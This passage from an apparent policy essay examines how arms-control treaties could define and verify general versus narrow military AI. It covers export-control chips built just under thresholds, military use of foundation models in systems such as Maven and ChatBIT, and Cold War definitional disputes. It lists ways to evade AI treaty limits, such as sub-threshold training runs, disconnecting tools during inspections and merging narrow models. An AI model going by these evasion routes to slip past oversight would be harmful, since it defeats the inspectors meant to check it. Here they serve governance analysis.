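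- *Performance density* is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It shows how advanced the design is, and it prevents buyers from getting round the rule with larger numbers of small modern chips.

A data-centre chip now needs a full export licence if its performance is at least 4,800, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lighter procedure applies to chips with performance from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92, and to chips with performance of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to 5.92. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres get easier treatment, so the rule still depends partly on declared purpose. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, about a year after Nvidia introduced the first of them.

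Nvidia then prepared three more chips for China, each just below one of the new limits. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives their specifications.

| Chip | Performance | Density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600 |

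Nvidia designed a chip to fit just within the limit both times, but the second rule worked much better. The A800 had the same processing performance as the chip it replaced, whereas the H20 had 15 percent of the H100's. Building right up to a limit does little harm if the limit measures what the government cares about, as the 2023 rule mostly did for training. But the rule did not limit memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, and the H20 had 96 gigabytes against the H100's 80. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20 as well, and that summer it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales.

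## Military foundation models that span several domains

American officials could classify Nvidia's chips from a specification sheet, but military AI systems are harder to classify because many new ones start as commercial foundation models that can already do many things. Armies then adapt these models, and some of the changes make the systems look much narrower than they are.

### From a commercial model to a military one

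Further training continues a model's original training on a smaller collection of military text, such as doctrine, past orders and intelligence reports. It adjusts the model's parameters, so the model learns the vocabulary and layout of an operations order. The model mostly keeps its general abilities, so if it could plan a holiday before, it usually still can, though perhaps a little worse. The work needs secure computers. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, said his department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

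Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its parameters. When an officer asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the classified files and adds them to the question before the model answers. The model can then answer questions about last night's satellite photographs.

Armies also connect the model to tools, which are other programs it can operate, such as a map, a database or a scheduling program. Each tool adds to what the whole system can do. Finally, they run the system on a closed network without an internet connection. This limits who can use the model and what it can look up, but not what it has learned. It also makes the model harder to classify as narrow or general, because a foreign inspector would need access to a secret network to test it.

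Only further training changes the model itself, and it mostly adds abilities. Withholding tools can still restrict a system severely. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official said that 20 minutes' work at home with a paid Claude subscription would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let staff build agents or use the model inside their inbox, though the comparison is rough because the models also differed. However, an administrator could lift these restrictions overnight. An army that wanted the model itself to be narrow would have to train a small one from scratch on limited data, because researchers have no reliable way to remove abilities from a finished model.

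### Systems in service in 2026

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes two kinds of AI inside it. Vision models, often trained for that one job, mark possible targets in satellite and drone images. A general language model answers officers' questions, searches thousands of those detections for patterns, and helps develop courses of action. An officer can pick a target, compare the available aircraft by distance and fuel, and order the strike, all on one screen.

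According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Maven's language model used to be Anthropic's Claude, and Central Command used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Shortly before the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over their contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved Maven to other companies' models, and Vincent quotes a senior official comparing how Maven's users liked OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

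Maven has also spread well beyond targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it now handles data on logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Every American combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO has had its own version since 2025, according to heise's *Palantir*. This spread makes a limit less likely, because weapons tend to be resistant to arms control once states have integrated them into their operations, according to research by the legal scholar Sean Watts that CNAS cites.

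GenAI.mil is a general assistant for the Pentagon's three million personnel. It launched with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It runs on a network for sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. By September, 1.7 million people had used the platform. Officials plan to put the same kind of model on secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has concluded that US forces are extending generative AI into more sensitive operational work. A rival may well describe a system as operational even when its owner introduced it for office work.

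Thunderforge is a planning system for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operations plans and orders, and compare courses of action in automated wargames, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). The contractor, Scale AI, supplies agents that work with Microsoft's language models and a software platform from the arms maker Anduril. Both commands were using it by October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in Breaking Defense. The digest also mentions an independent test in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster with no loss of quality. That figure deserves some caution because it is also the headline of a sponsored page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action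 (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

Chinese researchers have built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military question-answering model called ChatBIT from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues and hoped to extend its use from intelligence analysis to strategic planning and command decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but anyone with the file could ignore it. In October 2025 Reuters described a planning system based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers at Xi'an Technological University said it had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. These accounts rest largely on research papers, which are better evidence of what Chinese researchers want to build than of what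 army units use.

ChatBIT's military training would have been almost impossible to detect because it needed so little computation. If each of the 100,000 dialogues was 500 tokens long, the set came to 50 million tokens. One pass through it with a 13-billion-parameter model would have taken 6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 chip could do in about three hours.

### One planning model under seven tests

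Suppose an army downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It trains the model further on 20 billion tokens of military text, then connects it to intelligence files, supply databases and a program for running code. An officer asks it to get fuel to a port within ten days. The model reads reports of threats along the roads, drafts three options and writes a short program that assigns trucks to routes. When a bridge closes, it changes the program and redrafts the order, and the officer approves the result.

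| Test | Applied to the planning model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | A new system, so not on the list | Outside until the parties add it |
| Capability | Can do much of a headquarters' desk work, and other things if users ask | General |
| Visible features | Racks of computers in a guarded building | No answer |
| Measured difference | Same size and design as its parent model, with 0.13 percent more training | Same type as its parent |
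| Declared purpose | Military planning | Narrow |
| Breadth | One job, four jobs or an open-ended number | Disputed, but general on the better reading |
| Computing power | 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the adaptation; 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the parent | Below or above MIRI's limits, depending on which figure counts |

The owner could honestly declare that the model is for planning, but the declaration would reveal little about what else the model can do. An officer could use the same model, without further training, to look for flaws in an enemy's network software. Declared purposes also change, as Maven's spread from targeting to budgets shows. Official names don't help much either, because renaming an office doesn't change what its models can do. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about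 DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

The number of tasks the model does depends on how one describes staff work. The Pentagon's tender for Thunderforge describes reading information, comparing courses of action and writing orders as parts of a single "joint planning process". By that description, the owner could call the planning model narrow AI, since it does one job or a few related ones. A rival would count at least four jobs: intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and programming.

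The model's ability to program is the best reason to call it general. A model that writes and runs code can make its own tools for jobs that nobody listed. Armed forces want this flexibility. Vincent reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026) that technical specialists working beside operators at the U.S. Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war. If the army replaced the model's coding with a fixed scheduling program, it would have a better case for calling the system narrow, though the model could still read and write about anything.

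If a treaty defined types by measured difference, under something like SALT II's 5 percent rule, the military version would be the same type as its civilian parent. The adaptation leaves the number of parameters and the design unchanged, and adds about an eighth of one percent to the training compute. A treaty that permitted the parent would therefore permit the military version too. Test scores might give the opposite result, because if the extra training raised the model's score on a logistics test from 40 to 80, it would look like a new type. The SALT II negotiators could use a missile's diameter as a rough sign of how dangerous it was, but no measurement of a model's size tracks what an army gains from training the model on army files.

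Under the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty, an army could lawfully build its planning system only if it had downloaded the parent model before the treaty. The draft would prohibit training the parent model but allow running one that already existed. Further training the 70-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the level at which the draft would require approval. Two armies could therefore own identical planning systems even though only one had built its system lawfully.

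A list of named systems would have to specify whether it covered products or models. Maven kept its name and functions when the Pentagon replaced Claude, so the change would have mattered only under a list of models. Even under such a list, the army could put a listed model's unlisted successor into the same software a few months later.

The criteria of capability and breadth come closest to what worries the drafters of AI treaties, and the planning model is general under both. These criteria also require the most access, because testers would have to use the model with its tools and files. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, and that AI has no equivalent.

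### A single model or several joined together

An army could also divide the work among several narrow models and coordinate them with another program. Smack Technologies, an American company, is developing such a system, called Omega, for U.S. Special Operations Command. Vincent (2026), in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*, reports that Omega combines small models, each for one domain, with older planning algorithms that follow fixed rules. It links a commander's objectives, the tactics to achieve them and each unit's tasks in one plan, and can repair the plan within seconds when the situation changes. The company uses an outside language model only in limited cases and in a narrow role.

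This design has military advantages. Small models can run on computers near the front when communications fail, and the company can retrain one model without changing the others. The Pentagon is also short of computing power, and Stanley said in September that it needed models of "the right size and scope and shape" for each job. A rule that favoured narrow AI would therefore not always require armies to give up what they want. But Omega is still a prototype, while the general models behind Maven and GenAI.mil have a very large number of users.

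A joined system could do most of the planning model's work, so a treaty that classified each model separately might permit the joined system and ban the planning model, even though the military result would be nearly the same. The compute limits have the same weakness. Training twelve models like the earlier 7-billion-parameter one would take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP each, or 1.01 × 10²⁴ in total. The total is slightly above the level at which MIRI's draft prohibits training, but each model is far below it.

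Inspectors could still tell the two designs apart by giving both systems a job that neither owner had listed, such as explaining a chemistry paper. The single model would attempt it, while a set of narrow models would have no component for the job, provided that the coordinating program only passed work from one model to the next by fixed rules. If the coordinator were a large language model that interpreted requests and decided what to do, the system would contain a general model, however narrow the others were. The same would be true if one of the components could write and run any program.

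Keeping every component of the planning system narrow would be difficult. Truck scheduling is easy to separate, since programs without machine learning have done it for decades. Reading intelligence and drafting orders are harder, because a model that understands free text about any country, weapon or road has to be fairly broad. An army could use templates for its orders and a fixed library of programs instead of letting a model write its own code, but it would lose some ability to deal with the unexpected, which is much of the reason for wanting AI in a headquarters. Some military systems described as "several narrow models" would therefore fit that description and others would not, and inspectors would need to examine the coordinator to tell them apart.

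### Definitions in the talks on autonomous weapons

The most advanced negotiations on military AI, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern weapons that choose their own targets, not models that do many tasks. The participants have often disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

In April 2018 China submitted a paper that gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

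- a payload that is enough to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started;
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- the ability to learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must meet all these conditions at once, the definition excludes almost everything an army would want to buy. A weapon falls outside the class if it has a stop button or learns only under supervision, as Omega's models do when Smack Technologies checks new data before they learn from them. In a later paper, from 2022, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with characteristics like these, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. China could thus support a ban in Geneva while barely restricting its own programmes.

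The American definition is much wider. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after activation, explicitly including those that an operator can override. The United States could adopt such a wide definition because the directive bans none of these weapons outright. It requires senior officials to review most of them, and it exempts cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms.

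Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as any system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. This definition avoids arguments about autonomy, but it covers the Pentagon's assistant for filling in travel forms and excludes a targeting model that an intelligence agency or a contractor runs.

| Definition | Air-defence gun that fires by itself but has a stop button | Targeting software, with an officer ordering each strike | Planning model |
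|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| US directive | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Fujimoto and Benz | Covered | Covered if armed forces own or use it | Covered if armed forces own or use it |

The definitions of autonomous weapons exclude multi-domain military models because a person still gives the final order. Stanley said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Neither the Chinese nor the American definition would have covered Maven as long as an officer ordered each strike. Human approval does distinguish Maven from an autonomous weapon, but at that pace it may involve little independent judgement, and neither definition sets a minimum time or standard for it.

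On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Geneva convention (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026) agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The talks aim to produce the rules by 2028, but opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether they would be legally binding (CNA, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Most states wanted a binding agreement, but those that already have the technology were reluctant (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The drafters will have to choose a definition somewhere between the Chinese and American ones, and states that make these weapons will probably accept a wider definition only if the rules attached to it are weak.

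### How AI laws treat defence

Most AI laws avoid the problem by leaving armed forces out. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private company. If the owner also uses the system for civilian work, such as policing, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence altogether, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in China.

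These exemptions define systems by their declared purpose, with no right to inspect them. They make sense in a domestic law meant to protect consumers and citizens. In a treaty about general AI, the same wording would exempt some of the systems that rivals fear most, and a government could remove a civilian model from the treaty's limits by transferring it to its defence ministry.

MIRI's draft goes to the other extreme and does not list defence among its examples of possible carve-outs. The American or Chinese army would need an exemption to train a large planning model, and the other country could veto it. Neither general staff is likely to accept that readily. Asked about calls for a slowdown in AI, the Pentagon's AI chief said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). That is an argument against stopping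 alone, and it is weaker against a treaty that binds both sides, provided each can check which models the other's forces are running.

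## What the bomber and missile disputes predict for AI

No government has yet had to decide which of its own AI systems a treaty would ban, so any forecast of how it would behave has to rest on precedent. The nuclear record supports an argument with three premises:

1. Governments write and read definitions so as to protect weapons they value.
2. A line between narrow and general AI would cut through programmes they value.
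3. The features that make a model general are harder for outsiders to observe than a missile's dimensions, and easier for the owner to change.

If all three are true, an AI treaty should lead to disputes like those over the Backfire, the SS-25 and the radar near Krasnoyarsk. This prediction is based on only a few cases, mostly between two countries. The treaty could still be worth having, since it might restrain the parties despite the disputes.

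### Programmes that governments want to keep

The conduct of both superpowers supports the first premise. The Soviet Union described an early-warning radar as a satellite tracker, and the United States adopted a broader reading of the ABM Treaty when it wanted to test weapons in space. An earlier example dates from 1899, when the states meeting at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters. CNAS notes that Germany exploited this loophole early in the First World War.

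Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the problem is one-sided, because American institutions ruled out cheating on Cold War agreements, whereas China would ignore an AI treaty that the United States obeyed. They have a point about open breaches, since Congress refused to fund tests outside the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. But a government that respects the law can still reinterpret it, as the Reagan administration tried to do. The problem therefore applies to democracies too, though their disputes may be more public.

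These disputes also had causes inside each government. The US Air Force and the CIA disagreed about the Backfire partly because they had different institutional interests, and Soviet planners put the radar near Krasnoyarsk because the site was cheap. Some of the disputes might have arisen under any definition, which weakens the historical case for blaming the definitions. But that is little reassurance about AI, where even more organisations have interests to protect. Fujimoto and Benz, citing an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons.

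Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects those companies to work toward whatever condition would relax a treaty's limits, even if doing so doesn't serve the condition's purpose. Suppose the limit on training compute rose once a panel of experts agreed that developers could control more powerful systems. Companies would have a reason to fund research that satisfied the panel, whether or not it reduced the danger. Finke also expects some groups to try to keep the limits in place after they have stopped being useful. The forecast is plausible, but it rests on incentives alone, since none of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include START and the ABM Treaty, names a condition that would end it once the parties had met its goal.

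Interests inside the companies also differ. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Cappelletti, so some people who knew about a disguised system might report it.

The second premise depends on where negotiators put the line. A line near the models of late 2026 would affect Maven, GenAI.mil and much of the commercial industry. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill. If the line were well above existing models, no army would have to give up a system it uses. CNAS observes that this makes a ban easier because states do not yet depend on the weapon, but harder because they do not know what they would be giving up. The premise is therefore strong for a treaty that restricts today's general models and weaker for one that restricts only superintelligence.

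Governments would also have many definitions to choose from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 52 definitions of general-purpose AI and related terms in seventeen jurisdictions. Most describe what a model produces, such as text or images, and few describe its breadth. The European Union and South Korea both use thresholds for training compute, but the EU's is lower. A model trained with an amount between the two poses "systemic risk" under the EU's law but falls outside Korea's class, so a negotiator could cite one law to include the model in a treaty and the other to exclude it.

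### Why a general model is harder to inspect than a missile

A missile with better guidance may look the same as an older one. Writing about AI, CNAS similarly notes that a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one. Inspectors could ask to examine the software. But if the banned ability is in the software, the owner can install a new version after the inspectors leave, and can update a whole force much faster than a factory can build missiles.

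*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the broadest test of whether this matters. It covers 24 weapon technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, which make up 29 cases because some changed over time. For each, it examines how easily an outsider could distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armies and the civilian economy used the technology. Wide use matters because inspecting a widely used technology reveals more about everything else.

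| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. States reached agreements with few problems of this kind. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and later drones. Almost no agreements. |

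The only agreement in the bottom right-hand group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join that group and conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

Their evidence supports the third premise, but their forecast for AI goes further than the data. They left out enabling technologies such as electricity, which only improve other weapons, because states have little reason to limit them. Yet they also call AI an enabling technology, which makes it unlike most of the weapons they studied. They also tested whether outsiders could tell military uses from civilian ones, but a treaty that restricted every general model, military or civilian, would not need that distinction. It would need to separate narrow models from general ones. That may be just as hard, but no one has studied 29 cases of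 it, as they did for the military-civilian distinction.

The American Space Shuttle is probably the study's closest case to a general AI model. In 1978 the Carter administration wanted a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle, which had not yet flown, in the ban. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to damage it. The Americans said they would not use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

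The Americans had similar suspicions about Soviet satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections might reveal too much about American forces. Talks in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 all failed. The analogy with AI is close because the dispute was about what a versatile machine could do, and it could arise even if neither side was lying about its plans.

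The same study describes a more hopeful precedent. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles but could not reliably tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. It asked for inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and stood on well-known open pads, so the United States could tell them apart and stopped asking for inspections. Military AI might also become easier to recognise if armies built their own kinds of model, but at present they are adapting commercial ones instead.

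### Six forms the disputes could take

If the argument is right, evasions and disputes over AI treaties should resemble those recorded in arms control. The table gives an AI version of each, inferred from the precedents, and the evidence that would count against the prediction.

| Prediction | Precedent | AI counterpart | Anything like it so far? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States exempt an existing system by name | The Tu-142, which shared a listed bomber's design | A clause that permits a named military system already in service | Partly: MIRI's draft lets owners keep running existing models | States apply the test to their own best systems without exceptions |
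| An owner presents a new system as an update | The SS-25, which Moscow called a modernised SS-13 | A much abler model registered as a new version of a permitted one | No clear case | Owners register successors as new even when this brings more inspections |
| An owner removes a capability but can restore it | The Backfire's refuelling probe | A model with its tools disconnected during an inspection | Owners can do this, but no case of using it to evade a treaty | Inspectors with full access try to restore the capability and fail |
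| An owner relies on a purpose label | The radar near Krasnoyarsk | A general model declared to be for logistics | Laws exempt AI by purpose, but no proven false label | Records of use match the declaration for years |
| An owner designs just below a number | The Topol-M, 10 kg under a throw-weight threshold | A training run of 0.99 × 10²² FLOP where approval starts at 10²² | Yes, Nvidia's chips for China | Training runs do not bunch just below the limit |
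| An owner assembles a general system from permitted parts | The feared pairing of Backfires with tankers | Narrow models joined by a coordinating program | Prototypes, built for military reasons | Joined systems remain far weaker than single general models |

The prediction that parties will stay just under numerical limits has the best support. A state did this with a missile, and a company did it twice with AI chips, under rules that governments had written with AI in mind. Staying just under a limit requires no secrecy and is often legal. The prediction is also easy to test. Suppose a treaty required approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and in its first year developers reported 40 runs between 0.5 and 1 × 10²² FLOP and four between 1 and 1.5 × 10²². Unless the figures had been similar before the treaty, developers would probably be sizing their runs to avoid asking for approval.

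A limit on hardware encourages the same behaviour. Scher and colleagues would let anyone run up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. A developer could put 16 chips in each of a hundred rooms for about $50 million at their 2025 prices. Together, the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, if the developer could coordinate them without much loss. The proposal's definition of a cluster refers to a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the rooms might not count as one cluster. Even if they did, inspectors would still have to find them.

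MIRI's drafters expected something of this kind. Article VIII of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website restricts research into distributed training, training methods suited to consumer hardware, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. These clauses show what the drafters feared, which is weaker evidence than an actual case would be.

Exemptions by name are also likely, because negotiators have used them even in successful agreements. According to CNAS, the drafters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions wrote a simple prohibition and put the exceptions that states needed in the definitions. With AI, a government would probably ask to exempt a whole programme, such as Maven, so that it could change the programme's model without seeking another exemption.

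The prediction that owners will present new systems as updates rests mostly on analogy. AI developers release models in small steps under familiar names, but they have commercial reasons for that. The missile record supports a slightly different prediction, that an owner will choose whichever label brings fewer restrictions, as Russia did with the Topol-M and the RS-24. Owners would want their models to count as old if an AI treaty let old models keep running, and as new if it gave them a generous allowance for each new model.

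There is firmer technical support for expecting disputes over capabilities that can be removed and restored. Administrators already withhold tools from military models and can restore them in minutes. Drafters have started to respond, and the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar covers systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. But "easily" is open to dispute, as were the START rules on converted bombers, where the two sides disagreed about how permanent a change had to be. The United States converted its bombers openly, so this is a precedent for disagreement more than for cheating.

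*The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes replacing limits on computing power with a definition of AI "weaponization" based on intent and immediate capability. The definition would cover systems for intelligence analysis and logistics as well as ones that fire weapons. Intent is what matters morally, and the definition would spare a researcher who studies poisons for legitimate reasons. Between rival governments, however, it would bring back the problem of the Krasnoyarsk radar, since one side would have to prove the other's purpose. A government could also keep a capability that takes a week to restore, because it would not be "immediate."

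The evidence for false purpose labels is one important, proven example, the same radar. Labels for breadth may change sooner. In September 2026 OpenAI's president said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. The president could say so because the description was good for business and had no legal consequences. If a treaty required inspections or bans for "general" models, companies would probably stop using the word. If they kept advertising their models as general under such a treaty, that would be evidence against this prediction.

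The prediction that developers will combine permitted narrow models into a general system has the weakest historical support. The Soviet Union never built the tanker fleet that Americans feared would extend the Backfire's range. The technical argument is stronger, because several narrow models can already divide a planning task among themselves.

Public red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses in a treaty proposal, has led to the same idea. *A Narrow Path*, by the organisation ControlAI, proposes stopping development of the most powerful models for twenty years and requiring licences for models over a certain size. Apart Research ran a short hackathon to look for flaws in the proposal. In one scenario from the event, a Chinese laboratory trains several models below the licensing threshold, some of them on grey-market chips, passes an audit, and then merges the models into a much more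 capable system.

That scenario assumes that merging the models would work, which nobody at the event tested. A second warning from the exercise was that a local government proud of its AI laboratory might under-report the laboratory's work, so a treaty could fail even in a country whose national leaders meant to comply. Local officials in China under-reported air pollution in the 2010s to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The risk is probably not limited to China, since American states and cities also compete for data centres.

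### Counting chips when nobody can count abilities

Dodge and Hochberg object to the whole comparison with missiles. They call it a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that treaties can count and cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the inputs to it: computing power, chip factories, energy and skilled people. One model can write a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.)

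This is a strong argument against limits based on purpose or breadth, and it fits what happens to the military planning model under most definitions. CNAS similarly compares a promise of "no AI" in 2022 to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have said whether that earlier promise covered a civilian railway that carried troops. But CNAS draws a more moderate conclusion. States in that period adequately defined particular products of industry, such as submarines and aircraft, and their limits on those weapons failed because of how navies and air forces fought.

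Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing about quantities. They write that computing time and model weights (a model's parameters) are both unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. Yet they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools and access through cloud services. A government that can identify chips well enough to enforce that policy can also do much of the work of counting them.

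They would probably reply that export controls need no cooperation from the rival, whereas a treaty would require counting chips on the rival's territory, including chips it made itself. That difference is real, but the leaks they cite count against both policies. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of the West's control over the key inputs at five to ten years. A treaty based on counting chips would weaken over much the same period unless China let inspectors into its factories.

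Scher and colleagues base their treaty on counting chips but concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced ones. Large data centres, however, are much easier to find than a model's abilities. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, a data centre might belong with warships and aircraft, which have many uses but which outsiders can recognise. States reached agreements on many such weapons by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting what inspectors could see. Inspectors might be allowed to count chips and measure electricity without looking at any model. This is an inference from Vaynman and Volpe's categories, and they are less optimistic. They suggest that states should instead regulate what others do with AI, though they accept that states could then respond only after the damage.

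Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power only for military AI, leaving civilian companies unrestricted. They suggest that computing power may be a better measure of danger in military systems than in general ones, and call for research to find out. ChatBIT suggests otherwise, since its military training took only about three hours on a single chip. An army that can adapt a finished civilian model could stay within even a strict limit on military computing power.

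Counting chips would therefore restrict how large a model a country could train, but it would not show whether the model was narrow or general. Countries would argue instead over what counts as an AI chip and how high to set the limit. The evidence that designers build to just below a limit is strongest when the limit is a number.

### Treaties that outlasted their disputes

Famous disputes are a biased sample because historians write less about definitions that caused no argument. The parties did not dispute that the B-52 was a heavy bomber, and they did not need to debate the 5,500 km line for most missiles. Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of this bias by including every weapon technology that met their criteria. But they recorded whether states reached agreements and how they monitored them, so their data do not show what share of definitions led to disputes. We can therefore learn from the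 precedents how governments game definitions, but little about how often they do it.

The sample also leaves out negotiations that collapsed, such as the talks on anti-satellite weapons, because they produced no treaty definition to abuse. Evasion that nobody discovered is missing too.

Disputes can also make the accused side look worse than it was. In 1984 Reagan's advisory committee made 17 accusations of Soviet cheating and listed 15 other activities that it found suspicious but lacked the evidence to call cheating. Miller found in *SALT Shakers* that only a few of the 17 accusations concerned actual breaches of a treaty. In several of those cases, the Soviet Union had admitted missing a deadline and later complied. The United States also overestimated the Backfire's range and the laser at Sary Shagan.

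The record therefore supports a seventh prediction about as well as most of the others: governments will accuse rivals of hiding general abilities in models that are in fact narrow. An honest owner would find it harder to answer such a charge than the Soviet Union did over its suspicious silos in the 1970s, because even if the model failed a test of general ability, the accuser could say that the owner had hidden the ability or that the testers had used the wrong tools.

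Disputed treaties nevertheless restrained forces for years. In June 1985, four months after declaring the SS-25 a violation, Reagan announced that the United States would keep observing SALT II until at least the end of the year. He claimed only the right to build a matching new missile. The ABM Treaty lasted almost thirteen years after Moscow admitted that the radar near Krasnoyarsk violated it. It is hard to know how much either country would have built without these treaties, so their survival does not prove how much they achieved. CNAS reasonably counts partial success as success, since few agreements have avoided violations entirely.

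Supporters of an AI treaty rely on such precedents. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It presents them only as evidence that states have done similar things "to some extent".

How reassuring these examples are depends on the AI treaty's purpose. One extra type of missile made little difference to a country that already had about 1,400 ICBMs, and the two governments could argue about it for years while both stayed roughly within the limits. A treaty meant to slow military competition in AI could also survive some cheating, although a dispute as long as the one over the radar would outlast several generations of models. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would have much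 less room for error because, if its drafters are right about the danger, a single successful evasion could defeat it.

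## Keeping a definition workable after signature

A treaty can survive disputes over its definitions if the parties have a way to settle what the text means after signing. The nuclear and chemical treaties used several, with mixed results, and proposed AI treaties include others.

### A private committee without a judge

The Standing Consultative Commission consisted of two delegations that met in Geneva at least twice a year. It had no neutral chairman and could not issue rulings, so it settled a question only when both governments agreed. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them.

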